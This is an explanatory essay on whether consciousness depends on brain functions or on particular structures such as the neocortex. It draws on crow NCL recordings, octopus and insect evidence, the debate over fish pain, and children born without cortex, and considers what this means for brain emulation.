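# Bird, octopus and insect brains as evidence on whether consciousness depends on brain functions or on particular brain structures

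## The argument and the ideas it uses

Most of what neuroscientists know about how the brain produces consciousness comes from humans and monkeys, and in both the evidence points towards the neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. Birds, octopuses and insects have no neocortex, yet some of them show behaviour and brain activity that researchers treat as signs of consciousness in people. Some of the most direct evidence comes from crows. This matters for emulated human brains, which are computer models that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. If crows are conscious without a neocortex, would such a model need one to be conscious, or would it only need to do what the neocortex does?

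Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, set out two possibilities. The mammalian cortex may be required for experience, in which case no bird, fish or octopus has any, or it may be one of several kinds of brain tissue that can give rise to experience. Nieder took the crow evidence to count against the first possibility. That evidence alone does not establish the much stronger conclusion, which many people draw, that consciousness depends on functions, such as integrating information, selecting among it and giving it value, whatever carries them out. That conclusion would matter a great deal for brain emulation.

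### The terms

Consciousness in this debate usually means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, or there being something it is like to be the creature. A crow is conscious in this sense if a flash of light looks like something to it, even if it never thinks about itself. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, contrast this with access consciousness, in which the contents of a mental state are widely available to a creature's cognitive faculties and, in humans at least, open to report. They leave open whether one can occur without the other. This is a problem for animal experiments because they rely on a kind of report, such as a monkey holding down a button while it sees a face, or a crow moving its head. Nieder's definition of sensory consciousness even includes the ability to report. Anyone who infers experience from such reports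 is making the reasonable assumption that phenomenal and access consciousness usually occur together.

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which has four subregions in the early embryo. In mammals, one of these, the dorsal pallium, expands into the neocortex. In birds, the ventral pallium expands instead, and most of it forms clusters of neurons without stacked layers. An unlayered region at the back of the bird pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), has connections and functions much like those of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the neocortex at the front of the mammalian brain.

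Biologists call two parts homologous if they descend from the same part in a common ancestor, and analogous if they do similar work but evolved separately. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, the bird's dorsal pallium, which became the hyperpallium, is homologous to the neocortex. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), another region of the bird brain, is only analogous to the prefrontal cortex. Octopus and human eyes are also analogous. Both are camera-like, with a lens and a rounded chamber, and Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) cite them in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* as a striking case of independent evolution.

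A functional role is what a part or state does, described by its causes and effects. A realizer is the physical thing that fills the role in a given system. Pain, the usual example, is caused by injury and makes the sufferer pull away and want it to stop. If the firing of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre, fills that role in humans, it is the human realizer of pain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a silicon-based state in a Martian could fill the same role. Philosophers call it multiple realization when different physical things can fill one role.

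Biologists also use "function" for the advantage that made a trait spread through a population. Fitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with the ostrich, whose wing feathers descend from feathers used for flight and may now serve for display or temperature control. The argument about emulation concerns what a brain process does now, whatever it first evolved to do.

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. According to *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, the model would also need an adequate body, real or virtual, and emulation is far beyond current capabilities and possibly infeasible even in theory. An emulation of a person's brain would include a model of the neocortex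 because the scan would capture it. The open questions are how much of the neocortex the model must reproduce accurately, and whether a model of a neocortex could play the same role in experience as the tissue.

### The argument in five steps

The reasoning from crows to computers runs like this:

1. Birds, octopuses and insects lack a neocortex.
2. At least some of them are conscious.
3. What they share with humans that could explain their consciousness is functional: their brains do some of the same things.
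4. So consciousness needs those functions and does not need the neocortex or other particular human brain structures.
5. So an emulation of a human brain need only reproduce the functions in order to be conscious.

Few dispute that these animals lack a neocortex, since only mammals have one. However, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) point out in *Conscious birds* that the sensory areas of the bird pallium have layers and columns resembling those of cortex. The NCL, where the crow recordings were made, lacks them.

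It is much less certain whether any of these animals is conscious. In *Comparative animal consciousness* (2022), Irwin, Chittka and colleagues report a growing but not unanimous view that all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are conscious. They also list theories that limit consciousness to birds, mammals and some reptiles, and others that limit it to humans. The argument needs only one conscious species without a neocortex to refute the claim that consciousness requires one. The crow is a strong candidate because, in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Nieder's team found NCL neurons whose activity varied with what the birds reported, even when the stimulus stayed the same.

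The argument depends mostly on the claim that what these brains share is functional. Mallatt and Feinberg compiled a list of features that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have in common. Selective attention, memory for objects and events, and the coding of things as good or bad are clearly functions. But the list also includes structures, such as a brain of perhaps more than 100,000 neurons, many subtypes of neuron, and neurons that form maps of the body and the outside world. The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because Mallatt and Feinberg had picked out the conscious animals by two assumed criteria: detailed, mapped representations drawn from several senses, and elaborate learning from reward and punishment. We would expect animals chosen this way to share maps and memory.

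If an animal without a neocortex is conscious, then consciousness does not need a neocortex. The inference that consciousness needs certain functions is weaker, even if all conscious animals share those functions, because it moves from what the animals have in common to what makes them conscious. The step to emulation also assumes that the functions are enough for consciousness, while the evidence from animals could at most show that they are necessary. Every conscious animal needs oxygen, for example, but nobody thinks that a supply of oxygen is enough to make something conscious.

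Functionalism would close this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain depends solely on its role in the cognitive system, not on its internal constitution. But philosophers defend functionalism on general grounds, and someone who already accepts it doesn't much need the evidence from crows.

### What the common ancestors had

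Shared functions are better evidence when they evolved separately. If two animals inherited a function from a common ancestor, they may also have inherited the brain structure that produces it, and then comparing them cannot show whether consciousness depends on the function or the structure.

Birds and mammals diverged about 320 million years ago, or about 310 million according to *Avian Cytogenomics*. In a statement carried by idw, a German science news service, Nieder said that perceptual consciousness might have existed in their last common ancestor and been inherited by both lines, or might have evolved separately in each. If it was inherited, the parts of the brain that produce it could be ones that crows and humans still share. Fitch and colleagues mention models that place basic consciousness in the brainstem and the basal forebrain, well below the neocortex, and brainstem anatomy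 has changed little across the vertebrates. On such a model, the crow evidence rules out the neocortex as a requirement for consciousness, but the brainstem could still be one.

Octopuses and insects are useful here because they are much more distantly related to humans than birds are. Irwin and colleagues date the split between molluscs and the line leading to vertebrates to more than 550 million years ago. According to Mallatt and Feinberg, the last common ancestor of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods had no brain and no consciousness. If they are right, octopuses and humans inherited no brain region from a common ancestor, and any functions their brains share evolved separately.

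Biologists still argue about that ancestor. *Cephalopod Brains* reports that nervous systems became centralised more than five times, including in molluscs, arthropods and chordates (the group that includes vertebrates). *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* presents evidence for a single origin instead. It traces three stretches of regulatory DNA that help to build midbrain circuits, and reports the full set only in the genomes of animals with brains.

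In *Revisiting nerve nets*, Jokura and Jékely (2026) give two possible explanations for why some worms and vertebrates show a similar arrangement of active genes in their developing nerve cords. Their common ancestor may have had a central nervous system, or several lineages may have separately centralised their scattered nerve nets using the same inherited genes. Jokura and Jékely suspect that centralisation goes back further than biologists often suppose, perhaps to a ring of nerve tissue around the mouth. Such a ring would be far simpler than an octopus or human brain, but if they are right, the origins of those two brains are less separate than the argument requires. On every account, the ancestor had neurons, and all its descendants in this comparison still use them.

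### Two theories of the shared function

Brains contain many specialised systems that operate without awareness, such as those that analyse an image. According to global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when activity in one of these systems grows strong enough to set off a densely connected central network, the workspace, which makes the information available to many other systems at once. Researchers use the term "ignition" for this sudden, all-or-nothing spread of activity.

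Recurrent processing theory requires less for consciousness. It holds that signals first pass forward through the visual pathway without producing experience, and that experience begins when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. As Maldarelli and Güntürkün summarize the theory, feedback within the sensory areas is enough for visual experience, while feedback that extends to prefrontal areas also lets the animal report what it saw and hold it in working memory.

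The theories can therefore imply different conclusions about the same animal. An animal with feedback in its visual system but no central workspace would have visual experience according to the recurrent theory, but not according to the workspace theory. Both theories are also based mainly on studies of humans and other primates, so applying them to an octopus assumes that they hold for non-primates.

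Neither theory requires six cortical layers. Güntürkün (2021) observes in *The conscious crow* that workspace theory began with the cortex in mind but never explicitly required it. The theory does require a network in which specialised modules surround a core of heavily connected hubs. The bird pallium has such a network, and the NCL is its largest hub. This helps the case for conscious birds, but it also makes the contrast between function and structure less clear than the five steps suggest. Hubs and feedback loops are part of a brain's wiring, so a theory that describes consciousness by what a brain does can still require a particular kind of brain.

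### Three meanings of "structure"

In the same statement to idw, Nieder said that conscious experience is possible in "differently structured brains". Structure could mean the brain's gross anatomy, the layout of its circuits, or the material of its cells. The argument may work for some of these meanings but not others.

Gross anatomy covers which regions a brain has, where they lie, and whether their neurons form layers or clusters. The bird evidence is strongest on this point. If crows are conscious and the NCL contributes to their consciousness, then a region can contribute to consciousness without being layered or developing from the dorsal pallium.

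Birds are much less useful for testing whether consciousness depends on circuit layout, the pattern in which neurons connect, because their circuits resemble those of mammals. Nieder reports that the two groups converged on similar circuits and a similar network of modules and hubs, even though the bird circuits use classes of neuron with no counterpart in the neocortex. How much the cells differ is unsettled, since *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* reports that comparisons of gene activity show deeply conserved cell populations beneath the divergent anatomy. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs a certain kind of circuit can therefore accept that crows are conscious. A conscious animal whose circuit layout also differed would challenge that view, and the octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms, is a better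 candidate.

The material is what the cells consist of: living membranes, the chemicals that pass between neurons, and the metabolism that keeps the cells going. It hardly varies among animals, and the brains of crows, octopuses and bees all use living neurons. A software emulation of a human brain would replace this material entirely but keep the human anatomy and circuits, which are where these animals differ most from humans.

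## Signs of consciousness, and whether a missing neocortex cancels them

Nobody can observe a crow's experience from the outside, so the case for conscious animals rests on markers, which are behaviours or brain responses that researchers take as evidence of consciousness. Critics can argue that a marker is unreliable, or they can accept it and argue that something else about the animal, such as its lack of a neocortex, cancels it. If they are right about the neocortex, nothing that a crow, octopus or bee does could show that it is conscious, and the argument from animals to emulations fails at its second step.

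### How researchers choose markers

Some behaviour that looks conscious happens without awareness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can move their eyes to targets they do not consciously see. In *Fish and Microchips*, Michel cites this as a reason not to treat visual tracking as a sign of experience.

Human cases in which behaviour doesn't match what people report experiencing can also suggest better markers. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, proposes that perceiving something consciously makes certain abilities easier to exercise than perceiving it unconsciously. According to Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Birch's preliminary list has three such abilities: trace conditioning (learning that one event predicts another when there is a gap between them), rapid reversal learning (switching quickly when the rewarded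 and unrewarded options trade places) and cross-modal learning (linking information from different senses). Humans seem to need awareness of the stimuli to do these things, so an animal's ability to do them is some evidence that it is aware too. This assumes that the abilities depend on consciousness in other animals as they seem to in humans.

Other researchers start from theories of human consciousness. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) suggests looking in animals for the brain activity these theories predict, such as ignition or recurrent processing. Branding compares the risk to studying only winged corkscrews and concluding that opening wine requires a screw, when some openers pump air under the cork instead. You could discover that mistake by trying another opener on a bottle, but there is no equivalent test for consciousness.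 Building a general theory that could tell us which animals are conscious would require already knowing which ones are.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews proposes a method that doesn't require choosing a theory of consciousness. As Branding describes it, researchers identify the features that lead people to see one another as having minds, then look for other features that tend to accompany them. If researchers started only with human-like facial expressions, the first candidates would be humans and other primates. These animals share a prefrontal cortex, which would become a second marker and add other mammals to the candidates. The more of these features an animal has, the stronger the case that it is conscious.

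Researchers can also ask what function consciousness might serve, and look for animals that perform it. One popular suggestion is that consciousness helps animals weigh competing needs. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks inside their shells are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. A simple withdrawal reflex would not depend on the shell's quality.

### What a missing marker shows

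Branding finds that researchers disagree about animals with few or none of these markers. Some conclude that such animals probably aren't conscious. Others hold what Branding calls the asymmetry view, that a marker's presence is evidence of consciousness but its absence isn't evidence either way.

*Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) describes studies of patients diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis or visiting their home, and looked for the brain activity that these tasks produce in healthy people. About 20% could follow commands in tests of this kind, though they showed no sign of it at the bedside. These tests can also miss awareness, since some patients who do respond at the bedside show no matching brain activity during the imagery task.

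The problem is worse with animals, because their bodies may not produce the signs we know how to recognise. Branding compares markers of consciousness to a metal detector, which finds gold rings but misses titanium.

However, failing to find a marker must lower the probability of consciousness at least slightly. A marker supports consciousness only if conscious animals are more likely to show it than unconscious animals are, which means that unconscious animals are more likely to lack it. Branding accepts this about medical tests and so prefers to compare markers to a metal detector, but a silent metal detector also makes buried metal less likely.

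Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds that an animal is conscious, after we observe something about it, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(observation if conscious) ÷ P(observation if not conscious)

Suppose a hypothetical marker appears in 30% of conscious species and 1% of unconscious species, and we start with a 50% probability that a given species is conscious. Finding the marker multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to about 97%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.99 and lowers the probability only to about 41%. If 95% of conscious species had the marker, its absence would lower the probability to about 5%. The dispute is therefore about how common a marker is among conscious species, which nobody can measure without already knowing which species are conscious.

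Branding cites Feinberg and Mallatt's view that roundworms and flatworms lack consciousness, partly because they do not seem to weigh benefits against drawbacks and will not give themselves painkillers or rewards. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, a post on her website, Andrews says that, given the evidence from the roundworm *C. elegans*, we can accept that it is conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last and argues that we need a secure theory first. To develop one, she wants scientists to assume that all animals are conscious, as she had already proposed in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), and study how their experiences differ.

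### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to discount the evidence from a marker that an animal has. If the animal lacks the marker, there is no such evidence to discount. Michel imagines a simple robot that moans, shields the affected part of its body and runs away whenever something harmful touches it. A person who did this would probably be in pain. We don't conclude that the robot is in pain, because it has no brain or anything that works like one.

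Nineteenth-century physiologists argued for decades about a harder case, the decapitated frog. In an experiment that Michel recounts, a drop of acid on the frog's thigh made it raise the foot on that side and try to rub the acid off. When the experimenter amputated that foot and applied acid again, the frog tried with the stump, could not reach, and after a few moments used its other foot. Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the spinal cord could produce consciousness. Ferrier and Huxley accepted that the frog behaved this way but thought it was unconscious, in Ferrier's case because it had no brain.

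According to Branding, Birch thinks that showing a missing brain structure is not a defeater would require evidence from humans who lack that structure but are still conscious. Birch adds that anyone who knew this much could just work from a theory of consciousness. For the neocortex, some children might provide this evidence, and they have become important in the dispute over whether fish feel pain.

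### The argument that fish feel no pain

Michel lists several ways fish respond to injury that look like pain. Fish injected with a harmful chemical will leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one contains a painkiller. After being hooked somewhere, they can avoid the place for months. The fish may feel something in these cases, or their behavior may involve only nociception, the unconscious detection of damage to the body.

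The argument that they feel nothing, which Michel calls "no cortex, no cry", has a simple form:

1. Anything that feels pain has a neocortex.
2. Fish have no neocortex.
3. So fish feel no pain.

John Rose and colleagues defended this conclusion in several papers from 2002 onwards. Key (2015) summarises their case in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*. They argued that human awareness of stimuli depends on the cerebral cortex, that fish have neither a cortex nor a counterpart descended from the same ancestral part, and that pain arose late in evolution along with the cortex. They also argued that bony fish typically lack the nerve fibres that carry pain and have mostly fibres suited to quick escape. Michel disputes the last point, citing work that found nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, in bony fish.

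Key argues that fish behaviour can be explained without feeling. Goldfish without a forebrain still flee electric shocks, and fish without one can often still learn to avoid them, though more slowly. Fish that lose part or all of their tail fin keep swimming against a current and do nothing to protect the injury. A painkiller that calms a fish might be acting on its spinal cord, before any signal reaches the parts of the brain that could produce a feeling.

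These points weaken the behavioural evidence but do not show that fish feel nothing. If the rest of the brain can produce an escape on its own, escape is a poor sign of pain, but an intact fish might still feel pain while escaping. The fish that swims to a bare tank for a painkiller is also harder to explain as a reflex than a fish that darts away from a shock.

Key's requirement is looser than the first premise above. He lists features of the neocortex that he thinks pain requires: specialised sensory regions, maps of the body and the outside world, layers, columns, and strong connections within and between regions. But he also accepts "functionally analogous counterparts" to these features. He grants that birds probably have what consciousness requires, because regions of the bird pallium act like cortical layers and connect in similar ways. He denies that fish do, because their pallium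 seems to process sensory information diffusely, without the maps and fine circuits.

A conscious crow would therefore refute the claim that pain requires a neocortex, but not Key's position, which is about circuits. Birds have circuits of roughly the right kind. *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) bases his argument on the principle that "structure determines function". That principle allows different brains to be conscious as long as their structures do the same job, and leaves open how different those structures could be.

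### The evidence from human brains

The evidence that humans need the cortex to feel pain comes from brain recordings and studies of brain damage. Michel cites studies in which activity in the insular cortex, a region folded deep inside each side of the brain, rose and fell with the intensity of people's pain. Fast rhythms in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, tracked how strong the pain felt, not just the strength of the stimulus. Studies of people with brain damage also suggest that particular parts of the somatosensory cortex are necessary for feeling pain.

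The recordings alone cannot show that pain requires these regions, because the regions might be processing a feeling that arises elsewhere. Damage is better evidence because it shows what people lose when a region stops working. Key also cites a similar result from vision. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback to the primary visual cortex, they also disrupted people's awareness of what was in front of them.

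But the effects of damage vary. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces an interview with a man in whom an infection had destroyed the insular cortex on both sides. He said that he had a sense of self. When the interviewer asked how he would respond if told that his mind was someone else's, he asked when the transplant had been. This counts against the view that a sense of self depends on the insula. We can learn little from the interview about pain, which it did not cover, or about the role of the rest of his cortex, which might have produced his sense of self.

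Manzotti, whom Michel quotes, argues in a commentary on Key's work that we cannot infer that every organism needs what mammals happen to need. Birds, for example, need feathers to fly, but bats do not. Seth (2016), in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, likewise suggests that consciousness outside mammals, if it exists, may depend on different mechanisms. Michel counted versions of this reply in eight of the forty commentaries on Key's 2016 paper, though he thinks it cannot settle the dispute without circular reasoning.

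The answer may also depend on what counts as pain. In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, Derbyshire (2016) thinks circuits below the cortex might support a raw, immediate kind of pain in fish. He considers the cortex obviously necessary only for pain as a state of explicit knowing. Raw pain is a form of phenomenal consciousness, so on his account the missing neocortex would not show that fish lack phenomenal consciousness.

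### Children born with little or no cortex

A conscious human without a cortex would challenge the first premise more directly. In hydranencephaly, fluid fills most of the space normally occupied by the cerebral hemispheres. The medical review *Hydranencephaly* estimates that the condition occurs in about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies and notes that the midbrain and the thalamus, a relay below the cortex, are usually undamaged. Most affected children die before birth or within a few weeks of it, but some live much longer. *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly* (McAbee, Chan and Erde, 2000) reports survival of up to 19 years.

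Doctors routinely class children born without a cerebral cortex as being in a vegetative state. Alan Shewmon and colleagues challenged this in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), in which they assessed four such children and judged all of them to be conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, describes their study as the first to document such children's capacities at home, where they interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

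Merker (2007) added his own observations in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. He joined an online group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five families with children aged 10 months to 5 years. The children smiled, laughed, cried and arched their backs. They preferred certain toys and tunes, and responded differently to people they knew. A familiar adult could get a child to smile, then giggle, then become very excited. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a favourite toy.

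Merker thinks these children are conscious because the key mechanism lies in the upper brainstem, including the midbrain. On his account, this region combines information about the animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions so that the animal can choose what to do next. He holds that the cortex supplies much of the detail of human experience, but that experience does not require it. Merker developed this proposal from the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who reported on 750 operations for epilepsy. Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic, and the patients stayed conscious and kept talking.

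Those operations left most of the cortex in place, so they cannot show that people can do without all of it. Merker acknowledges that massive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex usually leads to a vegetative state, but he replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem systems that normally receive signals from the cortex. A child who loses the cortex before birth might avoid this disruption, but this explanation makes the brainstem theory harder to test on adults.

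#### How much cortex was left

Hydranencephaly rarely removes the whole cortex. Michel points out that nobody has precisely assessed how much cortex remained in the surviving children who respond to their surroundings. If some of the remaining cortex still worked, these children would not be examples of consciousness without a cortex.

Merker replies that surviving tissue is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus. He also points out that the children usually hear better than they see, even though visual cortex often partly survives and auditory cortex rarely does. This is good evidence that their hearing does not depend on leftover auditory cortex. Their poor vision is less informative, because optic nerve damage could cause it regardless of the state of the visual cortex. The difference between the two senses also does not rule out a contribution to the children's feelings from other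 surviving tissue, such as the strips of frontal cortex that Merker says can remain near the midline.

One older case avoids the problem. In 1926 the neurologist Gamper described a girl who smiled in the ordinary human way. An autopsy found no neural tissue above her thalamus, and the thalamus itself had not been functioning. Her case shows that a child can smile without a cortex, but not whether she felt anything when she smiled.

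#### Whether the responses were unconscious

Michel also objects that the children might respond without experiencing anything. Monkeys can look towards targets after surgeons remove their visual cortex, and people with blindsight can do so without awareness. Emotional reactions might also come from unconscious circuits below the cortex. In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes being awake from phenomenal consciousness.

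The blindsight comparison can explain visual tracking, but it explains much less of the other behaviour Merker reports. Playing a game that builds over time, preferring one tune and learning to press a switch for a toy are unlike moving the eyes towards a target. They involve perception, feeling and action working together, which is what Merker thinks consciousness is for. Controlled tests would make this evidence more persuasive, but most of it comes from one week of observation and from parents' messages, about 1,200 of which he saved because he found them informative.

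Merker also treats the children's absence seizures as evidence that they are conscious. In most people, these seizures are brief lapses of consciousness, and the parents say they can tell when their child is "back". Merker argues that only a conscious child could lose consciousness. But a child who responded unconsciously would also stop responding during a seizure, so the seizures don't show whether the children are conscious between them.

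*Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that the children's behaviour does not seem to require reflective consciousness. That may be right, but a child can feel pain without reflecting on it. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether the children's sleep has phases that differ in the way dreaming and dreamless sleep usually do. Finding such phases would provide another marker of consciousness, but it would be open to the same doubts.

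Michel adds that the missing cortex might itself be a defeater, a reason to discount the children's apparent signs of consciousness. This makes the disagreement very difficult to resolve. The children's behavior was supposed to help settle whether a missing cortex cancels such signs, but anyone who already believes it does will discount everything the children do. The diagnosis of a vegetative state has the same weakness. Aleman and Merker (2014), in a survey of families affected by hydranencephaly, observe that it rests largely on the assumption that such a loss of cortex is incompatible with consciousness. This assumption has practical consequences. Merker reports that parents often surprise medical staff by asking for pain relief for a crying child.

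Merker's view remains unpopular. According to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, the consensus in neuroscience is that human experience requires the cortex, and strong evidence supports this. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem hypothesis a minority view and reports that researchers more often think the upper brainstem enables consciousness without producing it. The same review finds that current evidence does not rule out that the brainstem is enough for some forms of experience.

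Key offers some experimental evidence against such a view of pain. Rats still lick and shake an injured paw after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, but morphine no longer reduces this behaviour as it does in intact rats. Key infers that morphine normally works by changing an experience that arises in the forebrain. The result suggests that morphine cannot suppress these movements without the forebrain, but it does not establish whether the operated rats feel pain.

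If Merker is right, consciousness doesn't require a neocortex even in humans, so the lack of one in fish or birds doesn't cancel their signs of consciousness. But his theory would not show that consciousness depends only on functions, because the children, crows and fish all inherited a brainstem. Klein and Barron have extended Merker's idea to insects, which have no brainstem, by looking for brain regions with similar functions.

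### What the two declarations claim

Scientists have twice issued public statements about which animals are conscious. The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness attributes the neurological basis for conscious experience to "all mammals and birds, and many other creatures, including octopuses". In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) read it as recognising consciousness in mammals and birds and raising the possibility of consciousness in the other creatures.

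The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, from 2024, covers more animals but makes a weaker claim. Its signatories see a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including at least insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs. Someone who thinks that fish probably feel nothing could still sign it, but someone who is certain of this would disagree with it, since fish are vertebrates. Andrews, who helped launch the declaration, wrote in a post about it that further study might show that some of these species are not conscious.

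Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, calls the New York Declaration a bellwether of scientific opinion. The signatures are useful evidence of what scientists think, but they add no observations of animals to existing studies. The signatories' judgements are also not independent. Klein and Barron note that the declaration relies heavily on behavioural markers, so if those markers are poor guides to experience, many signatories could be wrong for the same reason. Counting scientists would not settle the dispute over the neocortex either, because one side could cite the declarations as support for consciousness in fish, and the other could cite the consensus about the human cortex against it.

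## Birds: awareness-related activity in a brain region without layers

Behaviour can suggest that an animal is conscious without showing which part of its brain is responsible. In crows, researchers have also recorded individual neurons during a task, in a brain region without layers called the NCL. Maldarelli and Güntürkün call the result the first evidence, to their knowledge, linking an area of the bird brain to subjective experience. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the neurons' activity reflected what the crows experienced or only the answer they were going to give.

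### The bird pallium

As a bird embryo develops, its ventral pallium forms a long ridge that bulges into the fluid-filled space inside the forebrain. According to Nieder, the front part of this ridge grows into most of the adult forebrain. Some of its areas receive sensory signals. Two large areas, the mesopallium and the nidopallium, combine signals from different senses, much as the association areas of the neocortex do, and pass the results to areas that control movement. The NCL is part of the nidopallium.

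Neurons are so densely packed in bird brains that the pallium of a crow or raven holds about as many as that of a primate with a much larger brain. For years, researchers assumed that birds could do little complex thinking because they lacked a neocortex, according to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Are Far More Humanlike Than Once Thought*.

### What the crows had to do

Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two hand-raised carrion crows to report whether they had seen a grey square. Wagener and Nieder (2024), in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, describe each trial in detail:

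1. A small white cross appears on a screen. The crow faces it and keeps its head still, and if it moves too early the trial ends.
2. After 0.6 seconds of black screen, a grey square appears for 0.3 seconds on half of the trials. On the other half, the screen stays black.
3. The screen stays black for another 2.5 seconds.
4. A red or blue square appears, and its colour tells the crow how to answer.
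5. A correct answer earns the crow a food pellet or a mealworm.

The meaning of the colour depends on whether there was a grey square:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square appeared | Move the head | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The grey square appeared at five levels of brightness. The crows almost always reported the two brightest. The experimenters adjusted the two faintest for each bird so that it reported seeing them about half the time. These faint trials matter most because the crow's answer varied even though the screen showed the same thing each time. The two birds completed 22,447 and 18,548 trials.

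### What the late cue rules out

The coloured cue separates seeing the square from preparing a movement. A crow that has seen the square must move half the time and keep still half the time, and it can't know which until the delay is over. Neurons that fire differently during the delay for "seen" and "not seen" are therefore not preparing a particular movement, as they might have been if the crows had simply nodded whenever they saw a square.

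The crows could still have prepared in a more abstract way. After seeing the square, a crow could get ready to move if red appeared, and after seeing nothing, it could get ready to move if blue appeared. In this task "seen" always goes with "move on red", so a neuron that tracks one will also track the other. Swapping the meanings of the colours in some sessions would show which of the two a neuron tracks.

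### From brightness to report

The team implanted eight fine electrodes in the left NCL of each crow and recorded whatever neurons the electrodes picked up, without first selecting cells that seemed to respond to the task. They recorded 480 neurons, 174 in one crow and 306 in the other. On trials the crow got right, 262 of these neurons fired differently when a bright square appeared than when no square did.

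Such a difference could reflect the square's brightness alone, so the team also compared trials in which the crow reported a faint square with trials in which it missed an equally faint one. Around the time of the square, activity differed between these trials in 21 of the 155 neurons that had passed the first test. During the delay, it differed in 47 of 165. Some neurons belonged to both groups. With the test's 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce about eight such neurons in each period, far fewer than the 47 found during the delay.

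At first, the neurons' firing mainly reflected the brightness of the square. By the end of the delay, it carried almost no information about brightness and more about the crow's coming report. Wagener and Nieder trained a computer program to tell "yes" from "no" trials using only the faint squares, then tested it on bright squares and on trials without a square. It did best shortly after the square and again late in the delay, which suggests that the neurons responded similarly to every "yes", whatever the brightness.

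Primates show similar two-stage activity. In a monkey experiment that Nieder describes, both seen and unseen stimuli activated visual areas of the cortex, but only the seen ones set off sudden, strong and lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory predicts this pattern, and Nieder suggests that ignition in birds may happen in the NCL.

Individual neurons were not very reliable indicators of what the crow reported. Given one faint trial on which the crow reported the square and one on which it missed it, you could tell which was which about 65% of the time from the firing rate during the delay of a typical neuron in the group of 47. Guessing would give 50%. The 65% figure is somewhat inflated, because the team picked these neurons for firing differently on the two kinds of trial.

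The false alarms, in which a crow reported a square that had never appeared, are a fairer test because the team did not use them to pick neurons. Activity in the same neurons distinguished false alarms from correct "no" answers about 55% of the time. This is better than chance, so the activity matched the crow's report to some extent even when there was nothing to see. But the effect is small, and the measurements are noisy because the crows made few such errors.

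### Neurons that signal "absent"

Early accounts of the experiment described the NCL neurons as active when a crow reported the square and silent when it did not. Wagener and Nieder found that this was only part of the picture. Some neurons fired more when the crow reported a square, and others fired more when it reported that there had been none:

| | Fired more for "present" | Fired more for "absent" | Unclear |
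|---|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the square | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| During the delay | 19 | 28 | 0 |

The "present" neurons responded after about 0.18 seconds on average, and the "absent" neurons after 0.41 seconds. A square on the screen can trigger the "present" neurons, but something inside the brain must trigger the "absent" neurons because a blank screen contains no stimulus. Wagener and Nieder do not yet know what triggers them.

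The 2024 paper reanalyzes the 2020 recordings of two birds, so it is not an independent replication. Anything about those birds or that task that made the 2020 result misleading would also affect the new analysis. Some outside support comes from primates. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys also signal that a stimulus is absent, and some neurons in the parietal cortex of human patients fired more when the patients missed a faint vibration than when they felt it.

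Wagener and Nieder interpret the "absent" neurons as encoding a conscious experience of absence. They propose extending workspace theory so that the absence of a stimulus can also cause ignition, provided that the absence matters to the animal. It mattered to these crows because they earned food for reporting it correctly.

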